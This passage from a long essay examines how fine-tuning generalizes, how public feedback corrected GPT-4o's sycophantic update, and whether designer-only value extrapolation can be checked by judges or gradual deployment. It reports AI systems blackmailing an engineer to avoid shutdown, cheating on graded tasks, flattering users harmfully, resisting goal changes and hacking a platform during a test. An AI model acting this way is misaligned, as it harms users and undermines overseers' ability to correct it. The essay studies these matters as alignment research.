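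A rater pool's leaning on one subject probably doesn't usually change a model's behavior on others. In Ali and colleagues' experiments, feedback about toxicity had no significant effect on emotional awareness. Slight disagreement between women and men about a rude joke is not evidence of two very different characters, whereas 6,000 pieces of sabotaged code are strong evidence of a particular character. Mixing correct answers into the data also reduced the effect that Wang and colleagues observed, and ordinary preference data is always mixed.

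However, data need not be malicious to evoke a character. Betley and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 to answer requests for bird names with obsolete names from an 1838 book. The model began to behave like a person from the nineteenth century on other topics too, and Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* mentions that it would say a woman's place is in the home. Betley and colleagues call this weird generalization. By the same mechanism, a specification written in the style of Californian engineers might evoke opinions common among them, including some that its writers reject. Nobody has tested this, and the effect would be hard to notice by reading the specification. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that training text that looks harmless to automated monitors can still make a model broadly misaligned.

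In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found a case in which adding data from other users strengthened the effect of one user's data instead of diluting it. They trained small models on 600 requests for a bird's name from a user called Michael, all answered with archaic names. Afterward, at most 10% of the models' answers to Michael on general subjects sounded like the nineteenth century. When the researchers added 20,000 similar requests from users called James and Alice, answered with names still in use, the share rose to 72% for one model and 77% for another, but only when the user was Michael.

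Their explanation is that when a model is trained only on Michael's requests, nothing in the data links the old names to him in particular, so the model learns them as part of the task of naming birds. The contrast with James and Alice ties the old names to Michael. The same could happen with a small group of raters whose work has a recognizable feature, such as a dialect or a specialized subject. Feedback from a much larger group would then leave the small group's influence intact wherever that feature appeared. Without a recognizable feature, the effect should not occur, and it did disappear when Clarke and colleagues removed the name from a similar experiment.

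Misalignment of this kind can be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues used about 200 good examples to eliminate it from the model trained on insecure code. Pretraining also supplies many decent characters, and a little training can bring those out too. The original model still matters after narrow training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the pretrained model's internal activity from before the harmful training to partly predict which questions would receive misaligned answers.

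### Whether good training spreads as well

Astral Codex Ten describes a hopeful interpretation of these results that Yudkowsky and others have considered. Developers can never give a model an example of every good action. But if a few bad examples evoke a generally bad character, a few good ones might evoke the whole human idea of goodness that the model learned in pretraining. A small group of raters would then only have to provide examples that are roughly right, and the model would fill in the rest from what it had learned from human writing.

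Anthropic has tested something close to this. Its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well. Its misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for its choice, misbehavior fell to about 3%.

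Examples less similar to the test worked better still. In these, a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice in line with Claude's constitution. They matched the best results from the near-copies of the test with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader audit of its behavior. Training on the near-copies generalized less well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on them, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

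So both good and bad training can spread beyond the examples, but whether they do depends on what the examples teach. Astral Codex Ten reports an August 2026 study in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a Claude model on faulty tasks that rewarded cheating. The model cheated readily on graded tasks, but it still refused to help with a terrorist plot or escape onto the internet unless the researchers presented the request as something it would be graded on. Training on insecure code had changed a model's whole character, whereas rewarding cheating changed this model's behavior mainly on requests presented as graded. Without a reliable way to predict how far training will spread, developers can't count on pretraining to limit a narrow group's errors or to extend its good intentions.

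In the blackmail case, pretraining was the source of the problem. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude's safety training had not covered situations in which it acted on its own, so it fell back on expectations about AIs from its pretraining text, many of which probably came from science fiction. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. The researchers then trained a model on documents about the constitution and on new stories about admirable AIs, few or none of which involved blackmail. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

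Principles written by a few people corrected a skew that came from the writing of millions. This suggests that designers can have a lasting influence, but it is less reassuring about their mistakes. Anthropic measured success by its own idea of good behavior, and the experiment gives no reason to think that a plausible but mistaken principle, explained equally well, would have spread less.

### Whose writing the base model learned from

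Science fiction is only one way pretraining text misrepresents people. Someone who posts online every day contributes hundreds of times as much text as someone who posts once a year, and a person who never writes appears only in what others write about them. Santurkar and colleagues found that even base models represented Americans over 65 poorly. People also often write about things they don't want to happen, such as the murders in novels.

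The −6.9 in the career-advice example therefore measures how rarely writers gave that advice, and is only a rough sign of what the public would think of it. Raters' and writers' biases may partly offset each other if they differ, but shared biases add up to a larger one. Shared biases are likely to be common, since many raters are young, educated English speakers, and such people also write a good deal of the internet.

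### Knowing what others want and giving it weight

A superintelligence that carried out designer-only extrapolation would presumably know humanity far better than any current base model. It could predict what a fisherman in Ghana or a retired nurse in Ohio would want after years of reflection. This knowledge might seem to protect them from the designers' errors, as pretraining is supposed to protect users from raters' errors.

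But the two safeguards would work differently. In RLHF, the base model's log-odds enter the result directly, so other people's writing influences the model's behavior on its own, however roughly it represents them. The raters can outweigh that influence only if training pushes hard enough toward their preferences. Designer-only extrapolation has no such term. The AI's knowledge of other people would inform the designers' simulated selves, but it would affect the outcome only if those selves cared about it.

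For example, suppose the AI is considering a dam that would flood a valley but is worth 100 units to the designers. The designers think the valley's residents would lose 200 units, but they would actually lose 2,000. The AI builds the dam if 100 is more than the loss multiplied by the weight that the designers' extrapolated values give to other people's losses.

| Weight on others' losses | Decision with the designers' estimate | Decision with the true figure |
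|---|---|---|
| 0 | Build (loss counts as 0) | Build (loss counts as 0) |
| 0.04 | Build (8) | Build (80) |
| 0.1 | Build (20) | Do not build (200) |
| 1 | Do not build (200) | Do not build (2,000) |

Better knowledge changes the decision only when the designers give the residents a weight of 0.1. At that weight, the designers already cared enough about the residents but did not know how much they would lose, which is the kind of mistake that "knew more" should correct. At 0.04, the AI floods the valley even though it understands the residents perfectly. Defenders of designer-only extrapolation expect the weight to be high. If they are right, the AI's knowledge is extremely valuable, but it cannot determine what the weight is.

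An AI that knew little about its designers might correct their peculiarities by accident. Suppose the designers' view on some question is 10 points from the human average, and the AI has learned that groups of people typically differ from that average by 5 points. If its first observation of the designers shows the full 10 points but has a typical error of 5, its best estimate is that they are 5 points from the average. If it makes nine such observations and they average 10 points, its estimate rises to 9. The AI's knowledge of humanity pulls its estimate toward the average only while it is unsure what the designers are like, so a superintelligence that had studied them closely would reproduce their leanings almost exactly.

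Programmers could imitate the base model's contribution by giving the predicted volitions of other people some fixed weight. The extrapolation would then no longer be based on the designers alone. It would still differ from pretraining, because the AI would count what people would want on reflection instead of how often they had written something down.

Without any such weight, understanding other people accurately might even leave them worse off. An AI that could predict who would object to the dam, and what they would do about it, could use that prediction to avoid their resistance.

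## Whether public feedback could correct an extrapolated error

Users can still discover an error after release that training failed to remove. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, and if a new version behaves badly, they can complain until OpenAI changes it. Such corrections may be one reason small rater pools have done limited harm so far. If nobody could correct a superintelligence in the same way, the record of today's models would make designer-only extrapolation look safer than it is.

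### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has published two accounts of one such correction to GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. In an update released in late April, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

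An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.5 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 1 point higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the frank answer leads by 0.2 points (0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1). If its weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer leads by 0.1 and training favors it, even though neither signal has changed. Shapira and colleagues showed that strong optimization can turn even a small lead into a frequent behavior.

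OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The model did well on prepared test questions, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. Employees had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured it. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' unease and the trial users' approval, and it decided to release the model, which it later called "the wrong call".

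The release began on April 24 and finished the next day. The new version of ChatGPT flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which it supplied. Willison (2025), who writes a blog about AI, wrote on April 30 that several journalists had already contacted him about the problem.

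By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from usage data and complaints that something was wrong. Late that night, to reduce the harm, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The old model was back about four days after the new one had reached everyone.

OpenAI then began adding tests for sycophancy to its release approval process and promised to block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if trial users liked the model. It planned an early test that people could join to give direct feedback. It also promised to announce subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

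User feedback both contributed to GPT‑4o's sycophancy and exposed it. OpenAI admitted in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up shows only that someone liked one answer, and people often like flattery. In a complaint, users can describe a pattern across many conversations and explain what is wrong with it.

The episode doesn't fit the view that small groups cause errors and large groups fix them. The thumbs signal came from a far larger group than InstructGPT's forty contractors, and it helped make the model worse. A few expert testers sensed a problem before the public did. But the employees who approved the release were also a small group, and they recognized their mistake only after the public had used the model.

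The correction was also incomplete. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests how well models follow their developers' specifications, cites the update as an example of the gap between written promises and behavior. Eighteen months later, OpenAI was still warning its models about a related fault. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi discusses an example from the October 2026 version in which a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The bad answer slants the news to suit the user.

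### Consulting the public in advance

Complaints correct a model only after it has affected people, so developers have also tried asking the public beforehand. In a 2023 experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The resulting public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. A model trained on it showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's principles and was about equally capable. But the researchers decided which proposals to include and how to word them for training, and Anthropic kept its own constitution, later adding one principle from the experiment, about disability rights.

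OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a similar effort on the Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the best answer might be a matter of opinion. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned politics, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

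The 80% figure may overstate how much the participants agreed with the Spec. They never read it, and the model that applied it had already been trained on human preference data, so it may have interpreted vague rules in ways people liked. Also, all the participants could read English, and OpenAI had chosen the prompts.

Turning the rankings into rules required further judgment. In one approach, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and proposed changes that would increase agreement. In another, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want the model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals expressed what they meant.

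OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected others on principle or because they were impractical. Proposals that affected the highest-level rules were the least likely to be adopted. OpenAI had reasons to keep this control, since someone judging a single answer may not consider what would happen if people used the same permission for political persuasion on a huge scale. But in Coyne's terms, the public supplied evidence while OpenAI kept the authority, so if the reviewers had a blind spot, they might reject the proposals that could have corrected it.

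### Oversight in the 2026 Model Spec

OpenAI's October 2026 revision of the Spec covers models that predict what people would want on reflection. According to a passage that thezvi quotes, a model should consider how a user might respond to new information or more time to think. For example, it can point out that the user may regret sending an angry email. But it should not act on a guess about what the user would eventually choose as if the user had already chosen it. OpenAI wants models to take the same approach to instructions from developers and from the company itself.

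This rules out acting on someone's extrapolated volition without their agreement. Yudkowsky recommended much the same rule for how people treat each other. If Fred has heard the argument against his choice and still disagrees, a friend should accept his decision, because people are bad at extrapolating each other and too eager to interfere for someone's own good. But Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence needed different precautions. He thought giving Fred an AI that warned him about a fatal wish and then granted it would be little better than shooting him.

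OpenAI also added explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and correction, and plans to keep revising the Spec in response to research, real use and public comments, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). According to thezvi, the new section says models should support attempts to correct them or shut them down, make their actions understandable and report any evidence that they are misaligned. OpenAI still writes the document and sets the boundaries within which developers and users give instructions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), so the public can object to those boundaries but has no power to change them.

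Written guidance doesn't guarantee that a model will accept correction. CNA noted that the revision came after OpenAI disclosed that one of its autonomous agents had hacked Hugging Face during a test. Hugging Face is a platform for sharing AI models.

### What correction depends on

OpenAI could correct GPT-4o because four conditions held:

- People could see the error.
- The people it affected could complain.
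- Someone had a reason to listen.
- Developers could still change the system.

An extrapolated error would be harder to see, because a correct extrapolation may also look wrong. Yudkowsky was certain that something about even a very good future would horrify people alive today. He imagined Americans from 1800 seeing the America of 2000. He thought abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but that most of them would recoil from interracial marriage and might wonder whether abolition had been a mistake.

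Complaints are weaker evidence of error if good extrapolations also provoke them by seeming strange. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a new system is as likely to be bad as good, and a bad one causes an outcry 90% of the time. If good chatbots cause an outcry only 5% of the time, an outcry raises the probability that a chatbot is bad from 50% to about 95%. But if good extrapolations cause an outcry 60% of the time, an outcry raises the probability that an extrapolation is bad only to 60%.

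People might also struggle to explain what was wrong, and infants and people not yet born could not object at all. Yudkowsky hoped that the resulting world would have a few simple rules that anyone could learn. But he guessed that an AI would hurt people by arguing with them or even showing them its reasoning, because he thought they should develop their own philosophies instead of asking a machine for answers. He didn't think they had to agree with the AI, but they would be objecting to decisions whose reasons they could not examine.

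OpenAI had commercial reasons to listen to complaints, since unhappy users can switch to another chatbot and bad publicity can damage the company. A superintelligence that controlled the future would have no competitors, but in Yudkowsky's proposal it would still respond to people's objections because its purpose would be to carry out what humanity wants. He also expected people's actual votes to gain influence as people became wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions. If only the designers' values were extrapolated, only the designers could count on their objections and votes having this influence.

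OpenAI could fix GPT-4o quickly because it could still go back to an earlier version. Yudkowsky thought that programmers would eventually have to set an extrapolating AI irrevocably in motion and give up any special role. After that, only the AI's procedure for rewriting itself could correct a mistake, and the mistake might be in that procedure. He had realized early on that a self-modifying AI with a fixed goal would not let anyone alter the goal. For example, an AI built to maximize glorious deaths in battle would have a reason to resist a change of goal, because it would predict fewer such deaths afterward.

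### A judge who can only answer yes or no

Because this final step would be irreversible, Yudkowsky considered adding a check just before it. A "Last Judge", a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. He was not sure a human judge would be necessary. His general rule was to trust nothing until he had seen that it worked better than he did, and he thought further theory would show what kind of check this required.

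The judge might face very hard cases. Yudkowsky worried that an AI extrapolating each person separately might not let infants become ordinary adults, because a six-month-old doesn't wish to become one. The judge might see grieving parents and read a sophisticated philosophical defense of what had happened to their children, then have to decide whether to shut the AI down. Yudkowsky said that if he wrote down ten questions like this, he would not answer all ten correctly.

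Looking at the outcome also creates a moral hazard, because people who dislike it may want to change it. In Arbital's example, ancient Greeks who had extrapolated their values might be horrified to find a future without glorious deaths in battle. Overriding the result would defeat the purpose of extrapolating, but refusing to look could mean missing a technical fault that turned their world into paperclips.

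Arbital therefore suggests restricting what the judge can tell the programmers. The judge might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no. The programmers would then know that the result had failed but not why, so they could not keep adjusting the AI until it produced what they wanted. Arbital also warns that looking inside the extrapolation could be dangerous, because a simulated future might contain something able to take control of a viewer's mind.

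Defenders of this arrangement can reply that a veto is much safer than detailed control. A judge who could edit the outcome could write personal prejudices into it, but a judge who can only reject it leaves humanity, in Yudkowsky's words, "no worse off than before". A yes-or-no answer supplies at most one bit of information, compared with about 20 bits for a free choice among a million outcomes. But this assumes that waiting is safe. If another team were about to release a worse AI, rejecting a good one could be disastrous.

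A veto also does little good if the judge shares the designers' blind spots. Suppose the outcome reflects a mistaken value held by four of the five designers but only one in ten people worldwide. Suppose also that judges who hold this value approve the outcome and all others veto it. A randomly chosen designer would approve it 80% of the time, and a randomly chosen member of the public 10% of the time. If three randomly chosen members of the public each had a veto, the outcome would pass only 0.1% of the time.

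Adding outside judges would also block more good futures, though. If three judges each independently rejected a good future 30% of the time because it seemed strange, all three would approve only 34% of good futures. A judge as tolerant as Yudkowsky wanted would wrongly reject fewer of them, but a very tolerant judge might also approve something terrible. If the designers appointed the judge, they would also decide what counted as tolerance.

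### Limits on trying again

Each rejection gives the programmers a reason to try another version, so how well a veto protects the public depends on how many attempts they can make. Suppose that a judge rejects every version with a visible flaw and approves the rest, and that a team's attempts are independent. The table compares two hypothetical teams.

| | Careful team | Careless team |
|---|---|---|
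| Attempts with a good result | 50% | 5% |
| Attempts with a visible flaw | 40% | 85% |
| Attempts with only a hidden flaw | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of approval within 3 attempts | 94% | 39% |
| Chance of approval within 12 attempts | Over 99% | 86% |
| Approved results that have a hidden flaw | 17% | 67% |

Yudkowsky's limit of about three tries would hardly affect the careful team but would usually stop the careless one. With twelve tries, the careless team would probably win approval, and two out of three results approved this way would be flawed. Arbital's warning about projects that make a dozen attempts addresses this danger.

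The limit caps the number of attempts but still lets programmers choose between them. After a failure, Yudkowsky would let them extrapolate from something else, such as an idealized typical human or an imaginary civilization of unusually nice people. Using the imaginary civilization would require programmers to define niceness, which would give their own moral opinions another way to influence the result.

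The contributors' vote in Arbital's design partly avoids the problem of culture shock, because the voters are extrapolated versions of the people who built the AI and would understand a strange future better than a living judge could. The AI would weight their votes by how much each had contributed. It would ignore strategic reasons for voting no, such as hoping for a version they liked better, so the vote would decide only whether the result was too horrible to allow. Other people's extrapolated selves would not take the coming vote into account, since otherwise the contributors could influence the result merely by having the power to reject it.

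But if the extrapolation procedure were faulty, the same fault could affect both the result and the vote. The vote would also be nearly useless if only the designers' values were extrapolated, because the designers would be voting on their own extrapolated volition. If they had kept a mistaken value after reflection, they would have no reason to reject an outcome based on it.

It would make more sense to reverse the roles and let the rest of humanity's extrapolated volition vote on the designers' result. Outsiders could then block a disaster without having to agree on an alternative. But the AI would have to extrapolate everyone to hold the vote, so the designers could no longer justify a narrow base by saying that extrapolating everyone was impractical.

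### Expanding an AI's power gradually

Designers could give the AI power in stages rather than rely on one final verdict. At first it might only advise people. Later it might manage reversible projects in one town, then in a whole country, and people could withdraw the AI at any stage. Yudkowsky expected programmers to test and adjust the initial dynamic for years before it rewrote itself. Arbital recommends that a project's first advanced AI carry out only limited tasks.

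Gradual deployment would give people time to find mistakes while developers could still reverse them. It would also let people get used to strange but beneficial changes. If good changes then caused fewer outcries, an outcry would be better evidence that something was wrong.

The GPT-4o case shows one weakness of this approach. The update passed a trial with a small number of users because the trial measured whether they liked it. Designers who chose the wrong measure for an extrapolating AI could likewise approve stage after stage. Some errors also take years to appear. If the AI's responsibilities doubled every year and a mistake took five years to become visible, the AI would by then have 32 times its original responsibilities, and people might depend on it too heavily to switch it off. Other errors would not appear in any early stage, because they concern options that only a very powerful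 AI has, such as filling space with barely tolerable lives.

The designers would also have to decide whose complaints could halt the expansion. If only the designers could halt it, gradual deployment would catch accidents they regretted but not harms they approved of.
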